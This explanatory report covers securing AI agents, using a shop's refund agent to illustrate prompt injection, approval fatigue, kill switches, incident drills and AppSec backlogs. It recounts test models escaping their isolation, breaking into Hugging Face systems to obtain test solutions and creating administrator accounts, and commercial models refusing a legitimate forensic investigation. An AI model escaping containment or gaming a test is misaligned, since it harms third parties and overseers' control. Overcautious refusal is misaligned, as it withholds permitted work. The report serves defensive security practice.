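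An allow-list doesn't stop an agent from misusing an allowed action, so the shop should also watch for unusual refund volumes. The agent handles 150 refund emails in an eight-hour day, or about three every ten minutes. If emails arrived independently at that average rate, an alert at 12 refunds in ten minutes would go off by chance about once in 200 working days. Real emails come in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent. The shop would also need a weekly check for attackers who take one refund a day.

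### When approval becomes a habit

The shop asks for approval only on unusual refunds because people check requests less carefully when they see many of them. NIST calls this "consent fatigue" and compares it with a known attack in which someone with a stolen password sends the owner repeated login requests until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can teach people to approve by reflex, even without an attacker, because they want the work to continue.

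If the records show that a member of staff has approved 300 refunds in a row, typically in three seconds each, that person probably isn't checking the order history. But a run of approvals could also mean that every claim was honest. The shop can test this by adding one false claim a week to the approval queue, with a safeguard that prevents payment. If staff reject eight of the 13 false claims in a quarter, approval is stopping about 60% of them. With so few claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 85%, but the shop would know not to rely on approval alone.

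NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a sequence of actions in advance, as a way to request approval less often. This could suit a coding agent that needs to change twelve files for one task. It is less useful for refunds, where each claim needs its own decision. The approval screen should never ask for a password. NIST warns that MCP's feature for requesting more information from a user could be used to collect credentials, which would let the agent impersonate that person.

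### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to detect and investigate an agent. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the models were trying to get the solutions to the test.

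These models were far more capable attackers than a hijacked refund agent would be. But the two companies' published accounts of their response describe some problems that could happen in an ordinary company.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security alerts to separate real signals from daily noise, and the correlation between those signals revealed the intrusion. The agents had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that such alerts had previously taken too long to reach someone.

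The volume of evidence was also a problem. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. At a minute each, one person would need more than seven working weeks to read them. According to Fortune (2026), most of the actions failed, so much of that time would be spent on failed attempts. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log in hours. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish its investigators from attackers, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. A company that expects to use AI in an investigation should check in advance that its chosen model will do the work.

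Much of this evidence came from the attacking agent's own logs. Hugging Face found them on a code sandbox the agent had used and reconstructed its actions from them. A company can't plan on recovering an attacker's logs, and an agent's account of its actions may be wrong. A co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, therefore recommends rebuilding systems from known-good copies rather than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. Hugging Face did rebuild the compromised nodes. The shop should similarly rely on its payment service's records to establish which refunds went out, and treat the agent's notes as a lead to check.

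### Responsibility on the affected side

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know who was running the agents. It couldn't wait for somebody to accept responsibility, so it had already closed the flaws that let the agents in, revoked credentials and reported the attack to the police. It was also working out whether it needed to contact customers.

Only OpenAI, as the operator, could stop the agents at their source. It received an alert about suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The next day, its investigators contacted Hugging Face after finding the company's credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which helped to connect the two investigations. A dated list of revoked credentials can therefore be useful evidence in an investigation.

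OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to the same hacking test, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. A better detector wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the failure was in not acting on an alert. The shop can avoid a similar debate by deciding beforehand which events require a shutdown, such as any attempt by the refund agent to use a tool that isn't on its list.

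OpenAI is responsible for containing its models, but Hugging Face is still responsible for the flaws in its systems. Similarly, if the courier's agent tricked the shop's refund agent into paying false claims, the shop could seek compensation from the courier but would still have to protect its customers.

Official guidance covers affected organisations in less detail. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that these are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate models. The practices don't list identities and access tokens among the things to monitor, and their definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, so it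 wouldn't cover a hostile email that hijacked the refund agent.

The same article warns against deleting logs too soon. OpenAI notified Australia of a separate incident 84 days after the breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another. A company that keeps logs for 90 days would have had six days to save its evidence in the first case and none in the second. Keeping the refund agent's logs for 12 months, as its inventory entry specifies, would cover both delays.

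### Stopping the refund agent

Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends that organisations be able to interrupt agents, review their actions and reverse those actions where necessary. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the Australian government, calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning. A kill switch alone isn't enough, because the refund agent's work may continue after the agent stops.

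Suppose an analyst gets an alert on Saturday evening that the shop has paid forty refunds in ten minutes. She first needs to identify the agent. The payment log records the refund agent's identity with each payment, and the inventory lists its owner, tools and credentials. She should also check whether other copies are running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the relevant family of models by 23 July, then found another version on 29 July.

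Next, she adds a rule to the policy check that denies every request from the agent, which takes effect immediately. She then revokes the agent's credentials. Disabling its identity prevents it from getting new tokens, but a token it already holds may work until it expires. Without the rule, five more minutes at four refunds a minute could allow another twenty refunds, worth up to £2,000. The team must also look for any access the agent created for itself. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. The refund agent can't create accounts, but a coding agent might be able to.

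Some refunds may still be waiting in the payment service's queue. They will go out even though the agent no longer has access, because the payment service uses its own credential to send them. The analyst should pause the queue, along with automatic retries and any work the refund agent has passed to other agents. She shouldn't delete the queue, because it contains evidence and probably some legitimate refunds.

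She then preserves the records before anyone repairs or restarts the agent. These include the payment and policy logs, the emails, the agent's memory, the queue, and the versions of the prompt, model and tools. Revoking access first limits the losses without destroying these records, whereas wiping the agent's server could erase the memory entry that caused the problem.

The shop can now cancel false refunds that haven't reached the customer's bank and try to recover the rest. It can also restore the agent's memory from a copy made before the first hostile email, after checking that the copy is clean. It can't take back an email that contained another customer's address, which is a good reason to be stricter about what the agent can send than about what it can draft.

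Finally, the shop notifies the people affected. It should take the list of customers from the order database's own log of which records the agent read, and the privacy lead should decide whether the shop must also inform a regulator. If the attack came through a supplier or another company's agent, the shop needs to tell that company too. Before the head of customer service restarts the agent, the team should replay the attack in the test environment to confirm that the new limits block it and the alert goes off.

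### How shared accounts defeat the first two steps

This procedure depends on the refund agent having its own account. Suppose it shares an account called "customer-service" with a marketing agent, a nightly reporting program and two members of staff. The payment log shows that "customer-service" issued forty refunds, but not which of the five was responsible. The analyst may have to compare times and network addresses while the refunds continue.

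Even if she guesses correctly, she can't revoke only the refund agent's access. Disabling the account would also cut off the marketing agent, the report and both members of staff, so she may wait for permission. Changing the password could do more harm than good. If all the programs read it from the same file, the refund agent will pick up the new one and keep running.

Many of OpenAI's research workloads were designed to use the same credential for the internal package service that the agents misused, so a log entry under that credential wasn't enough to identify which workload had acted. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads.

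In Gravitee's survey, 58% of respondents had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, so companies shouldn't treat revocation as a rare emergency. A company with many shared accounts can start by giving separate accounts to the agents that pay, send or delete things, and leave low-risk agents, such as one that looks up the weather, until later.

### A timed drill

The shop can find most of these weaknesses by running drills. It sets up a copy of the refund agent that pays 1p refunds to a test customer, using the same kinds of credential and queue as the real one. The on-call analyst knows that drills happen but not when. The shop gives her one payment reference, without the agent's name, and starts timing her response.

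| Step | Target | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent and its owner | 3 minutes | The log shows only a shared account |
| Revoke its access | 5 minutes | The agent completes another action, or something else stops working |
| Stop queued work | 10 minutes | A refund goes out after revocation |
| Preserve the records | 1 hour | The only list of refunds comes from the agent's own notes |
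| Reverse its actions | 1 working day | Nobody has a clean copy of its memory |
| List who to notify | 1 working day | Nobody can tell which customers' records it read |

All the targets run from the start of the drill, and the shop can calculate the early ones from the money at risk. Forty £100 refunds in ten minutes cost £400 a minute, so a five-minute target means accepting a loss of £2,000 after the alert. If the finance director will accept only £800, the analyst has two minutes, which is too short to investigate, so the policy check would have to suspend the agent automatically after a certain number of refunds.

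The team should record both when somebody pressed the switch and when the agent last completed an action. A gap of several minutes usually means that an old token still works or that the queue is still running. The team should also repeat the drill after changing the agent's platform or credentials, and hold at least one drill a year on a Saturday night, when the people who know the system best are probably at home.

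## Ranking and fixing findings as the volume grows

Scans, tests and production alerts all produce findings, and somebody has to decide which to fix first and how. In ordinary software, a fix usually means correcting faulty code. But suppose a tester sends the refund agent the same email, which contains hidden text, 300 times, and the agent pays a false refund in six of those runs. There is no faulty line to correct, because the refund tool and the code that assembles the prompt both work as their engineers intended.

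### Five ways to fix the refund agent

The shop can still change the prompt, the model, the agent's tools, its credentials or the approval rules. These options vary widely in cost and in how far they guarantee a fix.

| Change | Cost | Side effects | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt | An hour's work, plus test runs | The agent may refuse more honest claims | Weak, because attackers can reword their emails |
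| Replace the model | Several days of retesting, and perhaps a higher price per email | Any of the agent's other behaviour may change | Moderate, until the supplier updates the model |
| Remove the refund tool | About 100 staff hours a month | Customers wait longer for their money | Strong, because the agent can't pay anyone |
| Narrow the payment credential | About a week of engineering | Staff must handle claims outside the new limits | Strong for what the credential excludes, none for what it still allows |
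| Require approval | 50 staff hours a month for every refund, or five for unusual ones | Some payments take longer | As good as the attention staff pay |

A new prompt or model changes how often the agent follows hostile instructions. Attack success rates differed greatly between models in Gray Swan's tests, so a better model may well help more than a better prompt. But neither limits the damage when an attack works.

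The shop could narrow the agent's credential so that the payment service accepts its refund requests only for orders from the last 60 days, and only once per order. An email requesting refunds on twenty older orders would then fail even if the model complied. A false claim about a kettle bought last week would still succeed, so the shop also needs to require approval for unusual refunds.

The team should rewrite the prompt that afternoon, because this takes almost no effort, but keep the finding open until the credential and approval changes are live. The head of customer service can accept the remaining risk once someone has measured whether the fixes worked. The record should include the model and prompt the decision covers, because the flaw can come back when the supplier updates the model.

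### Why severity scores fit agents poorly

Security teams commonly rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a base score from 0 to 10. The scorer assesses how an attacker gets in, how complex the attack is, and how much it harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The refund agent's flaw is hard to score for complexity. Anyone can send the email, which suggests low complexity, but it works only 2% of the time for reasons the attacker can't control, which suggests high complexity. Under CVSS 3.1, if the scorer rates the harm to integrity as high and ignores data leaks, the flaw scores 7.5 with low complexity and 5.9 with high. Many companies set different repair deadlines for those two scores. The EchoLeak scores from Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database differed by a similar margin.

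CVSS also has no field for a success rate, so the score could stay the same even if a new prompt reduced the rate from 20% to 0.2%. Another common system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a publicly listed vulnerability in the next 30 days. It has no score for the flaw in the shop's refund agent because that flaw isn't on a public list.

Expected loss is a better basis for ranking this flaw. If the shop receives 50 hostile emails a month and 2% succeed, it should expect one success a month. That success costs £2,000 if the email obtains twenty refunds, or £100 with a daily cap in place. The number of hostile emails is a guess, so the team should also record the worst plausible loss. It should rank data leaks separately because they are hard to price.

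### How a backlog grows

Security teams must divide their attention between flaws in agents and ordinary software flaws, which are also becoming more numerous because coding agents write more of the software and AI tools search it more thoroughly. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) studied almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote practically all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. These developers are probably keener on agents than most.

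Suppose 200 findings arrive each week and the team closes 150. The backlog grows by 50 a week, or 2,600 a year. If arrivals double and the team still closes 150 a week, the backlog grows five times as fast, by 250 a week, or 13,000 a year.

| New findings per week | Closed per week | Added to the backlog in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 2,600 |
| 400 | 150 | 13,000 |
| 400 | 225 | 9,100 |
| 240, after software removes 160 duplicates and false alarms | 225 | 780 |

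Working 50% faster still leaves a backlog of 9,100 findings. Working faster and also filtering new findings nearly stops the backlog from growing, provided the filter doesn't discard real flaws.

Backlogs are already large. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports data that the security company Contrast Security collected from production applications. The average application had 106 open findings in code written in-house, and teams fixed 3.4 a month. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take 31 months even if no new findings arrived. Fixing only the 22 findings of high or critical severity would take six and a half months.

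The total number of findings is a poor measure of risk, because 2,000 trivial findings may matter less than one working payment key in a public file. The total can also fall without anything being fixed. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* describes a ProjectDiscovery survey in which close to half of respondents admitted closing or deprioritising findings they hadn't fully checked. Among teams that did this, 57% said at least three-quarters of the findings they did check were real. A team should therefore record why it closed each finding, and count those it fixed separately from those it had no time to check.

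### Known flaws in production

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 902 IT and security professionals about flaws in live software. Miggo Security, which sells a way to block attacks on unfixed flaws, commissioned the survey. Eight in ten organisations had suffered an incident in the past year involving a flaw their team had already catalogued, according to Help Net Security's *Known vulnerabilities behind most application security incidents*.

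The Cloud Security Alliance's June announcement, *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026), compares the 97% incident rate among organisations that take four to seven days to fix serious flaws with the 77% rate among those that take less than a day. It omits the group in between, which appears in the Alliance's July article, *Proof is the Application Security Bottleneck* (2026).

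| Time to fix a critical or high-severity flaw | Share of organisations | Had an incident involving a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 9% | 77% |
| 1–3 days | 39% | 64% |
| 4–7 days | 35% | 97% |

The fastest organisations had more incidents than those that took one to three days. The fastest group had only about 80 respondents, but a 13-point gap is unlikely to be chance alone. Some of these organisations may have become fast because of an incident, or may be obvious targets that have to be fast. The table doesn't show that repairing flaws sooner would cut a company's risk by a particular amount.

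Respondents' reported repair times look optimistic. Help Net Security's *Automation, AI agents or people?* (2026) cites Verizon's median of 43 days to fully resolve a critical vulnerability, and Contrast Security's data gives an average of 92 days for the most severe flaws. These figures cover different organisations and flaws, but respondents who said "three days" may have been thinking of their last emergency rather than a typical repair.

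The survey also found that 70% of organisations had AI components in production, but only 18% could see in real time what those components were doing. The announcement describes the other 82% as lacking visibility, although half of the respondents said they could fully audit the components' behaviour after an incident. For the refund agent, a full audit would let the shop identify forty false refunds on Monday morning, while real-time visibility might let an analyst stop the refunds at the fifth.

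### Whether AI-written code causes more flaws

Checkmarx, which sells AppSec tools, commissioned a survey of 2,350 security chiefs, AppSec managers and developers in 14 countries in March 2026. *The Future of Application Security in the Era of AI* (Checkmarx, 2026) reports that 47% of companies where AI wrote 81–100% of production code were likely to ship software with known vulnerabilities, compared with 14% of companies where it wrote 1–20%. For the groups in between, the figure rose with the share of AI-written code, from 19% to 23% to 36%. The report describes this measure as "often deploying vulnerable code".

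This doesn't show that AI-written code caused the difference. The question was about companies' decisions to release flawed code, not how many flaws the code contained. A rushed company may use more AI and also skip more repairs. Suppose half of rushed companies and a tenth of careful ones often ship vulnerable code, regardless of how much AI they use. If 90% of heavy AI users but only 10% of light users are rushed, then 46% of heavy users and 14% of light users will often ship vulnerable code, almost exactly as in the survey.

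Checkmarx's other results add to the doubt. Companies that called themselves "highly mature" reported both the most AI-written code and the highest rate of shipping vulnerable code, at 42%. They may be overconfident, as Checkmarx argues, or may know more about the flaws in what they release. The share of organisations that knowingly ship vulnerable code also fell from 81% to 75% in a year when AI coding almost certainly spread.

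Baumann and colleagues ran the scanner Semgrep on real projects before and after each change and counted the new security findings per 1,000 added lines. Changes written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 findings, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. At those rates, a team that moved from 10,000 human-written lines a week to 30,000 agent-written ones would go from about one new finding a week to about 14.

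This is better evidence than a survey, but it still compares different people doing different work. A third of the findings came from a single rule about build scripts, so some of the gap may reflect who edits those scripts. Semgrep also raises false alarms and misses real flaws.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment from ETH Zurich, isolates one cause of flaws in agent-written code, which is insecure code already in the project. The researchers removed code from 20 places in five widely used C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, and asked agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. The researchers then built each project and ran an input known to trigger the original flaw.

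All five models, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure solutions fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the task was identical, the surrounding code must have caused the drop. The size of the effect in ordinary work is less certain, because the researchers deliberately chose places with a close match elsewhere in the project. When they asked three of the models to build web applications next to unrelated insecure ones, the share of correct and secure applications fell by only 3.4 points compared with working alone.

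The experiment has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people copy flaws less often. But if agents copy old flaws, a larger backlog produces more new findings, which the earlier backlog calculation didn't account for. A developer who fixes an insecure query should therefore search for similar queries and fix those too, especially in code that agents are likely to read.

So far, few published vulnerabilities have a confirmed link to AI-written code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that Georgia Tech researchers traced 35 vulnerabilities disclosed in March 2026 to AI-written code, up from six in January. The National Vulnerability Database logged more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, so 35 is about 1% of a typical month's total. The real share is probably higher because authorship is often hard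 to trace. The small number of confirmed cases may help explain why AI-generated code worried Zeltser and Yu's respondents least.

### Three AI scanners that rarely agreed

AI tools that search for flaws also add to the findings that teams must check. In Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, a simple scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Checking them all would cost about $128,000, at half an hour each and $72 an hour.

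The company then ran three scanners on a Java application of 50,000 lines. One used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with basic instructions. Another used the same model but divided the work among specialised agents, each looking for one class of flaw. The third was Claude Security, a commercial scanner built on Claude Opus 4.7. Together they produced 59 different findings, but all three scanners reported only three of these (5%). A single scanner reported 42 of them.

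Agreement could not have been high, because the specialised agents returned only eight findings. Even if the other two scanners had found all eight, the figure would have been 14%. The published counts are also inconsistent. The scanners returned 36, 8 and 19 findings, which total 63, but 42 findings from one scanner, 14 from two and three from all three would total 79. The 5% is therefore a rough figure, and it comes from only one application.

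If one scanner reports a flaw and two don't, the first may have raised a false alarm or the others may have missed something. Somebody has to check the finding to learn which, and also look for flaws that all three missed. Contrast Security's engineers checked the high and critical findings. The simple scan had missed the two clearest real flaws, which the specialised agents and Claude Security found, so a team that acted only on unanimous findings would have ignored both.

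The scanners also gave inconsistent results. Over three runs on the same code, only 17% of the simple scanner's findings appeared every time. A flaw missing from the next report may still be in the code, so a team shouldn't close a finding just because it has disappeared. Contrast Security sells tools that watch running applications, so it may have a commercial interest in these results. Newer models have also replaced the ones it tested, and today's scanners may do better. Its advice to keep AI scanning as one tool among several is still reasonable, because the two real flaws were missing permission checks, which simple pattern-matching often fails to detect.

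### Four proposed remedies

Respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey said proof that a flaw can be exploited would speed up repairs more than anything else. Their main difficulty in investigations was telling real threats from harmless findings, named by 54%, while only 4% named staffing or skills. A working attack on a test copy settles most arguments about whether a flaw matters, but such disputes arose in only about a third of cases. Nearly half of respondents blamed delays on the fear of disrupting the application, which proof does little to ease.

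A failed attack also doesn't prove that the refund agent is safe. If the rule were to fix only proven flaws, the others would stay open until an attacker exploited them.

**Temporary blocking in production.** A virtual patch is a rule that blocks an attack before it reaches the flawed code, which gives developers time to fix the code properly. In the survey that Miggo commissioned, 73% of organisations said they would probably adopt one that blocked attacks reliably with few false alarms. But only 17% let their existing web firewalls block application attacks automatically, mostly because the firewall lacks the context to do it safely. Palo Alto Networks' *An Inside Look into ASPM* finds that only 17% of organisations can put a temporary control in place within a day.

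For the refund agent, a rule that blocks a second refund to the same account is much better than one that blocks certain phrases, because it doesn't depend on wording. Every temporary rule needs an owner and an end date. Otherwise the rule becomes the permanent fix, and somebody may remove it years later without knowing why it was there.

A coding agent can write a repair in minutes, but a person still has to check it. If agents propose 200 fixes a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, a company needs nearly two full-time reviewers. Many companies are already short of reviewers. In a poll of 200 senior leaders for the software security company ArmorCode, 40% chose AI-generated code awaiting human review as their main software security challenge.

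False alarms make automatic repair riskier. When Contrast Security had three AI models vote on findings, engineers judged half of the findings that passed to be false. Applying fixes for them would have changed working code for no benefit. Repairs also may not last, since *PRECEPT* (2026) reports that coding agents that fix a flaw often reintroduce the same type of flaw in later sessions. Each automated fix should therefore come with a test that fails on the old code and runs on every later change.

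This remedy suits upgrades to a flawed package, where existing tests can show whether anything broke. It suits the refund agent less well, because a coding agent could write the daily cap but the head of customer service has to decide how high it should be.

Catching a flaw while a developer is writing the code keeps it out of the backlog. Almost all developers in Checkmarx's survey called the AI tools in their editors effective, but only 18% said they applied security continuously as they wrote. More tools probably won't help much if people have to remember to use them, so security checks should run automatically whenever a coding agent finishes a task.

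Sun and colleagues tested a simpler measure, a line telling the agent to follow security best practices. This made agents copy insecure code less often but didn't stop them. When asked to review their own flawed code, agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A review step could therefore catch many of the flaws an agent introduces, but the agents reviewed only flawed code, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. None of these measures helps if the head of customer service builds the refund agent on a low-code platform, because she never opens a developer's editor.

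### Signs that a team is falling behind

The age of open findings is a better warning sign than their number. Help Net Security's *Security debt is becoming a governance issue for CISOs* (2026) reports data from Veracode, another AppSec vendor, on 1.6 million applications. The share of organisations with at least one known flaw open for more than a year rose from 74% to 82%. A single such flaw puts an organisation in that group, so a large company will almost always be in it. More worryingly, 60% of organisations had a year-old flaw that was both severe and easy to exploit, up from 50%.

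Chris Wysopal of Veracode suggests targets such as halving the average age of high-risk flaws in six months. But if a new scanner adds 500 findings this week, the average age drops sharply even though nobody has fixed anything. Counting the high-risk findings open for more than 90 days is safer. A team should also track how often closed findings return, and whether agent flaws stay in the queue longer than code flaws. If they do, developers may be choosing the findings they know how to fix.

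### Extending AppSec or redesigning it

According to iTnews, Luke Bampton's AppSec team at Monash University in Australia supports more than 40 development teams, whose members range from experienced engineers to undergraduates. Bampton asks for consistent security outcomes without requiring them all to use the same tools. For example, a team like his could require every group to fix exploitable flaws in public applications within two weeks, whichever tools the group uses to find them.

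Bampton says finding vulnerabilities is faster than ever, but fixing them still lags because the university's ways of working predate AI. He expects AI to assess and secure code eventually, but for now he puts much of his effort into education and making sure developers know whom to call. The article is part of a sponsored series and gives no repair figures to show how well the team's approach works.

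He also thinks the fundamentals of application security still hold. Cohen (2026) takes a similar position in *AI Won't Kill AppSec; However, It Will Force Security to Scale*, calling for automated workflows, continuous testing and an inventory of AI components. People who want to extend existing practice would probably spend first on the inventory, on staff who can fix the findings, and on automating the routine steps between finding a problem and fixing it.

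The research firm Forrester thinks this won't be enough. Its *Agentic Development Security* argues that AppSec needs a new operating model, because the current one was built for developers who write code at human speed and scan it at set stages. Under the new model, software would make many security decisions according to policy, and autonomous agents rather than human reviewers would enforce the checks before release. Forrester regards flaw detection as a commodity and would probably spend first on a system that combines findings with information about what attackers can reach in production, then on guardrails for coding agents and automated repair.

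Forrester acknowledges that no vendor yet offers all of this, and it sells research that compares the vendors. Its later post, *The Future Of AppSec May Be Autonomous*, makes the more modest prediction that the successful products will be those that help teams make better decisions faster, which Bampton and Cohen could easily accept.

Both sides want better ranking and more automation, so much of the dispute is about whether software may close a finding without a person. The growing backlog supports Forrester's position, because a team can't double its reviewers every time the number of new findings doubles. But half of the findings that survived Contrast Security's AI panel were wrong, which is a reason for caution. Even with a new platform or a faster queue, a shop still has to decide how much refund fraud to tolerate.

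Rob Chapman of ArmorCode proposes a workable division in which automation handles repeatable, low-risk work, AI agents investigate whether an attacker could reach a flaw, and people accept risks and grant exceptions. He would also review the findings that reach people for types that software could handle next time. The shop could start by letting software close findings fixed by package upgrades that pass every test, with an engineer rechecking one in ten. If 100 rechecks over three months reveal no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 3%, and the shop can consider adding another type. Findings about what the refund agent may pay, read or send should stay with people for much longer.
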